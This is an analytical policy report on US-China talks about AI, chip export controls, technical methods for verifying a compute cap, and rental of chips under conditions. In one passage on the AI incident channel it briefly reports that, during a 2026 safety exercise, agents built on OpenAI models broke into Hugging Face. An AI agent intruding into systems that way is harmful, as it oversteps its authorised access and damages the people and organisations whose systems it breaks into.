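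Later that month Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Former Biden officials later said that China had tied progress on safety to easing the controls. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

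The Geneva meeting is the best evidence that the controls got in the way of safety talks, because Chinese officials there reportedly linked the two. But that account comes from the American side, and China, which wants chips, has good reason to ask for them whenever the United States wants something. The United States did not offer to ease the controls, so nobody learned what China would have given in return.

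### Nuclear weapons

In July 2024, China's foreign ministry suspended talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The chip controls had been in force for 21 months by then, but the ministry did not give them as its reason.

Four months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a longer document on military AI, which about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. China accepted the narrower Lima statement while its nuclear talks with Washington were still suspended.

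The Lima statement is a limit, but China probably gave up little by accepting it, since there was no public sign that it planned to let software launch its missiles. Compliance would also be very hard to verify. Inspectors cannot watch a decision that nobody has yet had to make, and an officer who approves whatever a computer recommends would satisfy the wording.

### The accusation against Nvidia

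On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to report their location, and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely.

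Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off-switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence. Reuters reported in August that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert. The trackers gave Chinese buyers a reason to be suspicious, though they do not show that the H20 has a backdoor.

Beijing also had a commercial motive, because discouraging H20 purchases helped Huawei. Whichever motive mattered more, a Chinese regulator has publicly called location reporting a security threat. An agreement that relied on American chips to report their locations would have to overcome that objection.

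### Beijing and Washington, 2026

The 2026 summits took place during a trade truce. In autumn 2025 the United States had extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China had responded with much wider controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi's main aim was probably to protect the truce. CSIS judged in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls and to gain time. The official readout of the main talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), covers trade, Taiwan and military contacts but not AI or chips. AI did come up elsewhere in the visit, and Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the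 meeting had moved AI into a more practical framework for dialogue.

In September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held talks on AI safety in New York. Xi then told Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). He also called for human control over AI and joint work against its misuse.

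The official list of results, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It does not mention chip controls. The White House announced the same two steps but called the first the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both texts. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and said that Xi seemed to like his replacement. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

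### How the incident channel might work

The governments have not published rules for the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each would probably need technical staff to handle the reports.

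One likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If a Chinese company's agent did the same to an American hospital, the company would have to notice and tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to decide that the case was serious enough to tell Washington. Either might keep quiet, the company to avoid punishment and Beijing to avoid revealing what its AI could do. Nothing announced so far would let Washington check whether China had left anything out.

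The channel could still keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, because staying silent might lead to retaliation, but a government that ordered an attack would not report it.

Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when relations were tense. But China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

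### Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the measures violated understandings between Xi and Trump, and threatened countermeasures. The two leaders still met in Shenzhen three days later, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies.

According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about chips or military AI and does not report a separate round of the dialogue promised for November.

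The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China confirms the agreement, it would go well beyond Lima, because it would cover conventional weapons too. For now it rests on an American official's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would also have to decide which actions count as major.

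China then passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, which would have brought the ban back into force. China extended the suspension on 24 November, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options".

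As of early December, Trump and Xi planned to meet again on 14 and 15 December at the G20 summit in Miami. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site, listed trade, AI regulation and Taiwan among the expected subjects. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Why Xi stopped raising chips

Kyle Chan of Brookings found it strange that export controls did not come up in the September talks, since Xi, he says, regularly complained about them to Biden. In The Korea Times, Chan attributes the change to China's growing confidence that it can make its own chips. If he is right, Washington has less to bargain with than it had in 2024.

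The Chinese list of September's results is weak evidence for this, because a list of things two governments agreed on would not normally include a dispute. The US trade representative also said his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks, so Chinese negotiators may have thought it pointless to ask. Triolo suggested that the silence also reflects pressure on each government at home not to appear to make concessions on chips.

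Chinese officials had not dropped the complaint entirely. After the September summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should not take a "defensive posture" towards each other in AI. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that he also said the "fairness" both leaders had endorsed included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". American policy is hard to reconcile with that definition. Trump said after Shenzhen that the two countries could build safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead.

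China's reaction in November suggests that it has come to tolerate the old controls but still resists new ones. Its ministries protested, while Xi kept the dispute out of the published account of his meeting. This lets Beijing object to a rule without risking the talks.

### How far China has gone

China is now talking about AI safety and has agreed to exchange information about incidents. Whether it will share anything useful depends on rules that the governments have not announced.

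China has accepted one limit on AI jointly with the United States, on nuclear weapons, and reportedly a second on other military decisions. Both concern how armed forces use AI, and neither would restrict the size of a training run, the number of chips in a data centre or the abilities of a model, which proposals for an AI safety agreement usually limit.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to assess and register many public chatbots and similar services, mainly to control political content and protect public order. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments, which included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. These measures show that the government can regulate its AI industry and that companies recognise some of the risks. But Beijing can change the rules at any time, and foreigners have no right to check compliance.

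China has not accepted inspection of its AI. The United States has not publicly offered to open its own data centres in return, so the public record does not show whether China would refuse reciprocal inspections. McGuire told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve given their current relationship. He still thought dialogue could build some confidence and help both governments understand the dangers.

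### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

The Chinese steps in the table may not be responses to the American ones beside them. The table includes seven occasions on which the United States tightened its controls. The three months after each, counting overlaps once, cover about 16 of the 49 months between October 2022 and the Shenzhen meeting. A Chinese step unrelated to the controls would therefore have about a one in three chance of following a tightening within three months.

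China took part in seven talks, summits or statements on AI in this period: Bletchley, Geneva, Lima, Paris and the three summits of 2026. By chance alone, we would expect two or three of them to follow a tightening that closely:

7 × 16/49 ≈ 2.3

The three that did were Bletchley, Paris and Shenzhen. The dates therefore don't suggest that tighter controls either encouraged or discouraged talks, but with seven events, only a very strong effect would show.

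Other things that may have influenced China also changed over the same years. Two months before both governments agreed on the incident channel, the attack on Hugging Face gave them a new reason to discuss accidents. The trade truce gave Beijing a reason to be cooperative in general, including on AI. Xi also has to prepare for a Communist Party congress in 2027 and may want calm relations with Washington until then. Timing alone is not enough to distinguish the effects of these events from the effect of chip policy.

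Washington also chooses when to impose controls. If American officials hold back new ones before delicate talks, those talks will tend to succeed and the controls will look less harmful than they are. The November 2026 rule is a slightly better test because its timing seems to have depended more on American politics than on anything China did about AI. The rule followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese spying. China still held the meeting, but the two leaders had planned it since September, and cancelling it would have endangered the truce. Xi's decision to go ahead mainly shows that he valued the relationship more than an immediate protest.

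## What would China have to let others check, and does denial make checking harder?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the compute in any one training run at 10²⁶ operations, about five times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. China would have to declare its AI chips and let foreigners confirm how many it had, where they were and what they were used for. Other governments would also look for undeclared chips in China. The United States would have to accept the same checks.

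*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing matches its description and checking that nobody is computing in secret. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient alone, so the others could still work if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
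| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Each side has to trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and a trusted cluster re-runs samples of declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
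| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | It depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Third countries cannot easily check the findings |

Governments could begin using the last three layers with fairly little preparation, but the first three need much more research before they could withstand a determined government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise found that most technical methods are years from being ready, but that physical access can often replace them. China would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections under an early agreement than under a later one.

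### Declaring and counting the chips

China would start by listing each AI chip's serial number, owner and site in a shared registry. No such international registry exists, but public sources already show who owns most frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners.

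Inspectors would then visit the sites and compare the serial numbers with the list. They would not have to look at every chip. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors check *k* of them at random:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 1 percent of the chips on China's list are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But this check cannot reveal chips that China left off the list.

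In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assessed methods that the United States could deploy within about a year to enforce its export controls. They rated on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but expensive and invasive. They also warned that inspectors can be deceived. US prosecutors allege that people in the Supermicro smuggling case staged an inspection, so inspectors should test whether the equipment works and look for signs of tampering. A stronger check is attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key.

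Cameras would reduce the number of inspection visits, as they do at nuclear sites. UN inspectors in Iraq also installed remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands.

Another proposal is to pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send in those chips within a day or two. Avellar and Grunewald suggest sending them to US embassies and consulates. The burden would be light, since data centres replace faulty chips anyway. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of its A100s and H100s a year. China would probably not send its chips to an American embassy, where officials could examine or alter them, so an agreement would need a site that both governments controlled.

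### Confirming where the chips are

Some chips can also help to show their own location. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because networks also add delays.

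Engineers have demonstrated a simple version on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, and they rate the method as new but potentially highly effective. It works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it doesn't cover chips in transit or in storage. It also depends on the chip keeping its key secret, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded that chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

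This method would have to locate chips more precisely for an agreement with China than for export controls. American officials want to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, whereas treaty inspectors would want to know whether a chip in China was in the data centre its owner had declared. That requires a server very close by or a visit. A rougher check that showed only which region a chip was in might be easier for Beijing to accept, because it wouldn't reveal the exact site.

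### The Chip Security Act

Congress is promoting location checks as a way to enforce denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts differ on how much the bill would require. Avellar and Grunewald read it as requiring location verification, while ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's text did not force companies to add location tracking or remote off-switches. A June text from the US House of Representatives (2026) gave the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted.

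The Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported that the version congressional leaders cleared in early December would direct the department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Senate's original bill, published by US Congress, would also cover what happens after a sale, including credible reports that a chip has moved, changed hands or been tampered with.

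Nvidia had resisted such requirements, but on 30 November it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during US government inspections. It covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5 percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that earlier in November, Nvidia had required the software only of companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status.

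TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the software supports signed attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on Hopper chips. The H200s that China has bought legally are Hopper chips.

### Why a shared tool would have to be different

Nvidia has tried to make its monitoring software acceptable to foreign customers. They install it themselves, they can read its code, and it cannot switch off a chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A Chinese company could therefore check what the program sends, but it would still have to trust Nvidia, which designs the chips and runs the service that receives the data. China's internet regulator has already called location reporting by American chips a security threat.

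The same tool would be of little use to a Chinese inspector in Texas, because an American company would be vouching that American data centres comply, and many of those data centres belong to its best customers.

In a jointly designed system, both governments would examine the hardware and software before installation. Both would receive the same readings, and neither could change the device without the other. Fleet Intelligence helps keep chips out of China, whereas a shared system would be meant to let China keep its chips and show that it was using them within the rules.

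### Establishing what the chips are doing

Counting and locating chips does not show whether a training run has broken the cap. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, or about 1.2 × 10²⁷ a year, twelve times the cap of 10²⁶. The owner would have to show that the chips had been used for permitted work, such as answering users' questions or training smaller models. If inspectors could confirm 95 percent of the computing, the remaining 5 percent would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to break the cap. Under a cap of 10²⁵, they would have to confirm more than 99 percent.

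One way for inspectors to confirm declared work is to have samples of it re-run. The owner keeps the code, the data and saved copies of the model at different stages of training. Inspectors choose a short stretch of training at random and have it repeated on a separate cluster to see whether the result matches. This needs a cluster that both countries trust not to leak the model, and nobody has built one. AI chips also do not always produce identical results from identical inputs, so inspectors need a reliable way to tell harmless variation from a false declaration.

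Sensors outside the chip could show whether it is training a model. Two trials in late 2026 tested this by measuring the electric current drawn by a single Nvidia H200. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Its detector distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were new to it. When the researchers disguised training in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99 percent of it for three of the disguises, but did worse on the fourth until they added a second test.

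Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, training a detector only on permitted work so that it would flag anything different. It found all 188 episodes of model training hidden among other work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are promising results from a very small test. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, whereas frontier developers train far larger models on tens of thousands of chips. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Inspectors might ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands at once, which a large training run should set off. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, because a faulty one can make the detector miss training.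 Both sides would therefore have to supervise the recording.

Limiting the connections between chips could make some of this monitoring unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links outside it. Each group could run a model for users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to enter the building to check the cabling but would not have to see any code.

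The same survey discusses flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), in which a secure processor beside each AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips it could connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The survey estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Such a device could also enforce rules, so Beijing would have reason to fear that the United States could use it to shut down China's chips. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

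### Keeping secrets during inspection

Each side would risk exposing the models, data and code that give its companies their advantage. A full list of data centres would also help a military planner choose targets. In return, each government would learn the same things about its rival, but that might not make up for the loss to a company whose model leaked.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that would reveal much less. The device would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and calculate a hash of everything that passes through them. A hash is a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the data. Anyone who has a piece of data can check whether it matches the hash, but no one can work backwards from the hash to the data.

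Checking a Chinese data centre would go roughly like this:

1. The device sends the hashes to the foreign inspector, while the company stores the original data.
2. The inspector later picks some hashes at random.
3. The company sends the matching data to a secure facility, which confirms the match and checks the work behind it.
4. The facility tells the inspector whether the work complied, without showing the data.

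The sampling formula applies here too. If the company misreported only 0.1 percent of its records, checking 3,200 of them would have a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however much data the site handled.

A chipmaker can hide unwanted circuits in a processor, which is an especially awkward problem between the United States and China. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single test good enough to rule this out against a capable state, so their device has no processor that both sides must trust. A simple optical splitter lets the company see every signal sent to the inspector, so it can confirm that only hashes leave the site.

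The device exists only as a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would monitor traffic entering and leaving the data centre, which would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out but would not stop the run itself. Taps on the links between chips would show more. The scheme also needs inspectors to confirm that no other cables or transmitters are in use, as well as the secure facility, which has not been built.

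### Looking for undeclared sites

Foreign governments can start this search without China's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

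Electricity records have a similar limit, and obtaining them requires either help from Chinese power companies or spying on them. A steady demand of 10 megawatts is conspicuous, but smelters and paper mills have it too. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 that use more than 0.1 megawatts.

People may know about sites that satellites miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests rewards and secure reporting channels for informants, along with checks of customs and financial records that could reveal large purchases. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would use rewards to enforce export controls, giving informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

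An American reward for reporting violations would do little to persuade an engineer in China who could go to prison for claiming it. Wasil and colleagues propose regular face-to-face interviews for cases where a government stops staff from reporting violations. China would have to let foreigners speak to its engineers in private, which might be harder to accept than a sensor on a power cable.

### How many hidden chips would matter?

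The answer depends on the cap. Assume that a violator has 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds, and runs its H100s at 40 percent of their theoretical speed:

chips needed = cap ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4 × 15.6 million)

| Cap on a training run (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 180 days | Approximate power | Share of China's chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 160 | 0.16 MW | 0.008% |
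| 10²⁵ | 1,600 | 1.6 MW | 0.08% |
| 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ | 160,000 | 160 MW | 8% |

The last column uses Epoch AI's figures, which imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. Of the four proposed agreements with a fixed cap that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two set it at 10²⁷, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴.

A cap of 10²⁷ looks fairly practical to verify. A violator would need a site as large as a major commercial data centre, and verification would still work if inspectors missed a few percent of China's chips. A violator could break a cap of 10²⁵ with a site small enough to escape satellites, so verification would depend on a nearly complete chip count or on informants. A cap of 10²⁶ falls in between. Satellite images should reveal a 16-megawatt site in the open, but Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s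 if a government works to conceal them.

As training methods improve, the cap has to fall to give the same protection. If it fell from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the number of hidden chips that matters would fall from 16,000 to 1,600. Training spread across several sites would also make smaller sites worth finding.

### What denial adds to the task

Smuggling has given China a large stock of chips without reliable records. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about forty times the number needed to break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. Erich Grunewald told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that a single smuggled shipment can contain 10,000 chips. Avellar and Grunewald support the export controls but acknowledge that diverted chips will complicate a future agreement because nobody can easily track or reclaim them.

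Sellers' records could still help. They would list many of these chips as being in places such as Malaysia. If Malaysia joined the registry and could not produce them, the number missing would suggest how many had gone to China. Beijing would then have to explain chips it had not declared, though it could say they had gone elsewhere.

Chips made in China do not carry Nvidia's keys, so the American system for confirming a chip's identity and location does not work on them. Huawei could build a similar system, but Washington would distrust it for the same reasons that Beijing distrusts Nvidia's. Sensors and network taps outside the chip would be fairer to both governments, but researchers would have to repeat the H200 trials on Huawei's Ascend chips to learn how well current sensors work on them.

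Inspectors would also have to enter Chinese chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think the world can track new AI chips because so few companies make them, and only three make their high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would have to track China's separate supply chain as well, including SMIC's factories and the Chinese companies that make memory and assemble the chips. If they missed 2 percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026, about 17,600 H100-equivalents would go unregistered in one year, enough to exceed the cap.

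Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors with full access should be able to count them far more accurately than that. The difficulty is getting access, because SMIC has learned to make advanced chips without the best foreign tools and would not want people from the countries that deny it those tools to see how. Denial is only partly responsible for this difficulty, since the factories would need inspection even if Washington lifted every control.

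On the other side, denial has left China with fewer chips to count. Suppose that free trade would have given it 6 million H100-equivalents, all with sales records, and that inspectors overlook 2 percent of recorded chips. They would miss 120,000. With 2 million chips, 660,000 of them smuggled, they would miss about 27,000 of the others. Denial would then leave fewer chips uncounted overall as long as inspectors found at least 86 percent of the smuggled ones:

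(120,000 − 27,000) ÷ 660,000 ≈ 14% missed

These figures are only illustrative, and the 6 million is invented, but they show that a smaller stock can more than make up for poor records if China declares most of what it smuggled. China would be less likely to declare it if American prosecutors could use the list.

Controls also keep chips concentrated in fewer countries, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts as an advantage because fewer governments have to take part. This does not help with China, because any such agreement would need its participation whether it had 2 million chips or 6 million.

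Enforcing denial may produce some useful methods for verification. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export controls offer a chance to test registries, inspections and location checks before an international agreement needs them. Engineers would learn how often the checks fail and what they cost. But Beijing would first encounter these methods as part of a system for denying it chips, and might then refuse them in a treaty even if they worked.

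Smuggled chips will also remain a problem for years after smuggling stops. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate, only about 3,000 of the 660,000 would fail each year. Older chips will probably fail faster, but inspectors would still need China to declare the hidden stock because they could not wait for it to wear out.

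## Could China rent computing power under conditions instead of buying chips?

If Chinese companies rented AI chips abroad, the chips would never enter China, so nobody could hide them there. A developer in Hangzhou would send its code and data to a data centre in another country, train its model there and download it. The chips' owner could measure and limit how much computing the developer used, and could end the rental.

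Chinese companies already rent computing power. Until November 2026, they seemed not to need an American licence to do so, at least as officials enforced the rules. The US government now requires one for large rentals, and it could attach conditions to these licences or refuse to grant them.

### How a tenant differs from an owner

A country that bought chips could keep using them after leaving an agreement, whereas one that rented them would keep only the models it had trained and what its engineers had learned. Renting therefore solves much of O'Keefe's problem of finding benefits that do not arm a member that leaves. It also makes chips more like reactor fuel than centrifuges, because the country uses up its computing hours and has to ask for more.

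An owner can also cap a tenant's work without looking at it. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed for 16-bit operations, it could perform at most:

2.88 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is a tenth of what a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need. But the company could save a partly trained model and continue training it in another data centre, so the data centres' owners would have to compare their records.

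A tenant with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in the first month or so of its contract, and cutting it off afterwards would not undo that work. The owner would therefore have to set any limit on dangerous models before the job began.

### The 2025 proposal to rent

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (Gertz, Egan, Tobin, Heim and Pottinger, 2025) responded to the deal that gave the US government 15 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China. The paper argued that the deal gave up leverage, and that renting would earn money too and keep China dependent on American technology, without handing over the chips.

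An American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer at any time. It could also check customers for links to China's armed forces, and customers would find it much harder to pass on access than chips. Nvidia would earn money by selling chips to the cloud company, which would earn money by renting computing power to Chinese customers.

RAND also argued that each renewal would be a chance to negotiate, whereas companies replace chips only every three or four years. With monthly contracts, Washington would get 36 to 48 such chances in that time.

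Renting might also let Washington offer Blackwells, which it has refused to sell to China, without losing possession of them.

The proposal's stated aim was to "permanently maintain" America's lead in AI chips, so Beijing would have good reason to accept the offer only until China could do without the rented computing power. The customer checks were meant to catch military links, but a company without them could still build a dangerous model. To support an AI safety agreement, rental contracts would need other terms, such as a limit on training runs or a safety test before release.

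### A rented job from start to finish

Suppose the company renting 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Singapore wants to train a model that reads medical scans. The data centre first establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns the company and who will receive the model.

Attestation comes before the job starts. An outside checker sends each chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a description of itself and its built-in software in a report, then signs the report with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in the chip. The checker compares the signature with the manufacturer's records. The random number shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one.

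The server then calculates a hash of the program the customer wants to run. If the hash matches one on a list that the customer and the licensing authority have both approved, the customer's computer releases the keys that unlock the customer's data. Even a small change to the program would produce a different hash, so the data would stay locked.

While the job runs, the approved software keeps a signed record of the number of chips and hours used. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, the job would perform about 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 60 days, so the contract might set a limit of 5 × 10²⁴. The host would end access if the job reached that limit, if a chip failed to produce a valid report or if the licence expired. It could do so by turning off the machines, without the customer's help.

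Attestation proves that a genuine chip of a given type was running specific software at a certain time, as long as nobody has stolen the chip's key. It cannot show the purpose of the work. The same training program can learn to find tumours in scans or tanks in satellite images, depending on the data. The host could also ask for a hash of the data, but this would show only that the data had not changed since someone examined it. Attestation also cannot show who really directs the customer or what happens to the model after it leaves the data centre.

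This method is more useful when the condition is a procedure. The approved software could test the finished model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen, and release the model only if it passed. The signed record would prove that the test was run. A dangerous model might still pass, and the customer could later retrain a safe one to be dangerous.

### What the United States now requires

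The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume of computing power" to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

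The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this into numbers of chips. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
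| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |

At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, 758 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year. They would need about two years to perform as many operations as Belfield estimates it took to train GPT-4. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could therefore adapt existing models or run small experiments, but it could not train a frontier model.

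Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among several sites that work as a single system. The rule adds up the computing power of these "linked data centres", even if the link is only digital. Sites that are not linked seem to have separate allowances. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the count as covering the access that restricted companies receive at a site, which suggests that several small Chinese customers would share one allowance.

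The rule applies to data centres outside the United States, including those that American companies run. It doesn't cover chips in data centres in the United States, because those chips haven't been exported. A host could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule, but would need one to supply the same number from Tokyo.

A data centre may also need a licence long after it buys its chips. If it starts supplying Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold, US officials treat this as a new transfer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that chip suppliers must warn buyers about this when the original sale doesn't require a licence.

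### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Before selling to a data centre, a chip seller must now obtain the results of the centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, even indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, officials presume that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale.

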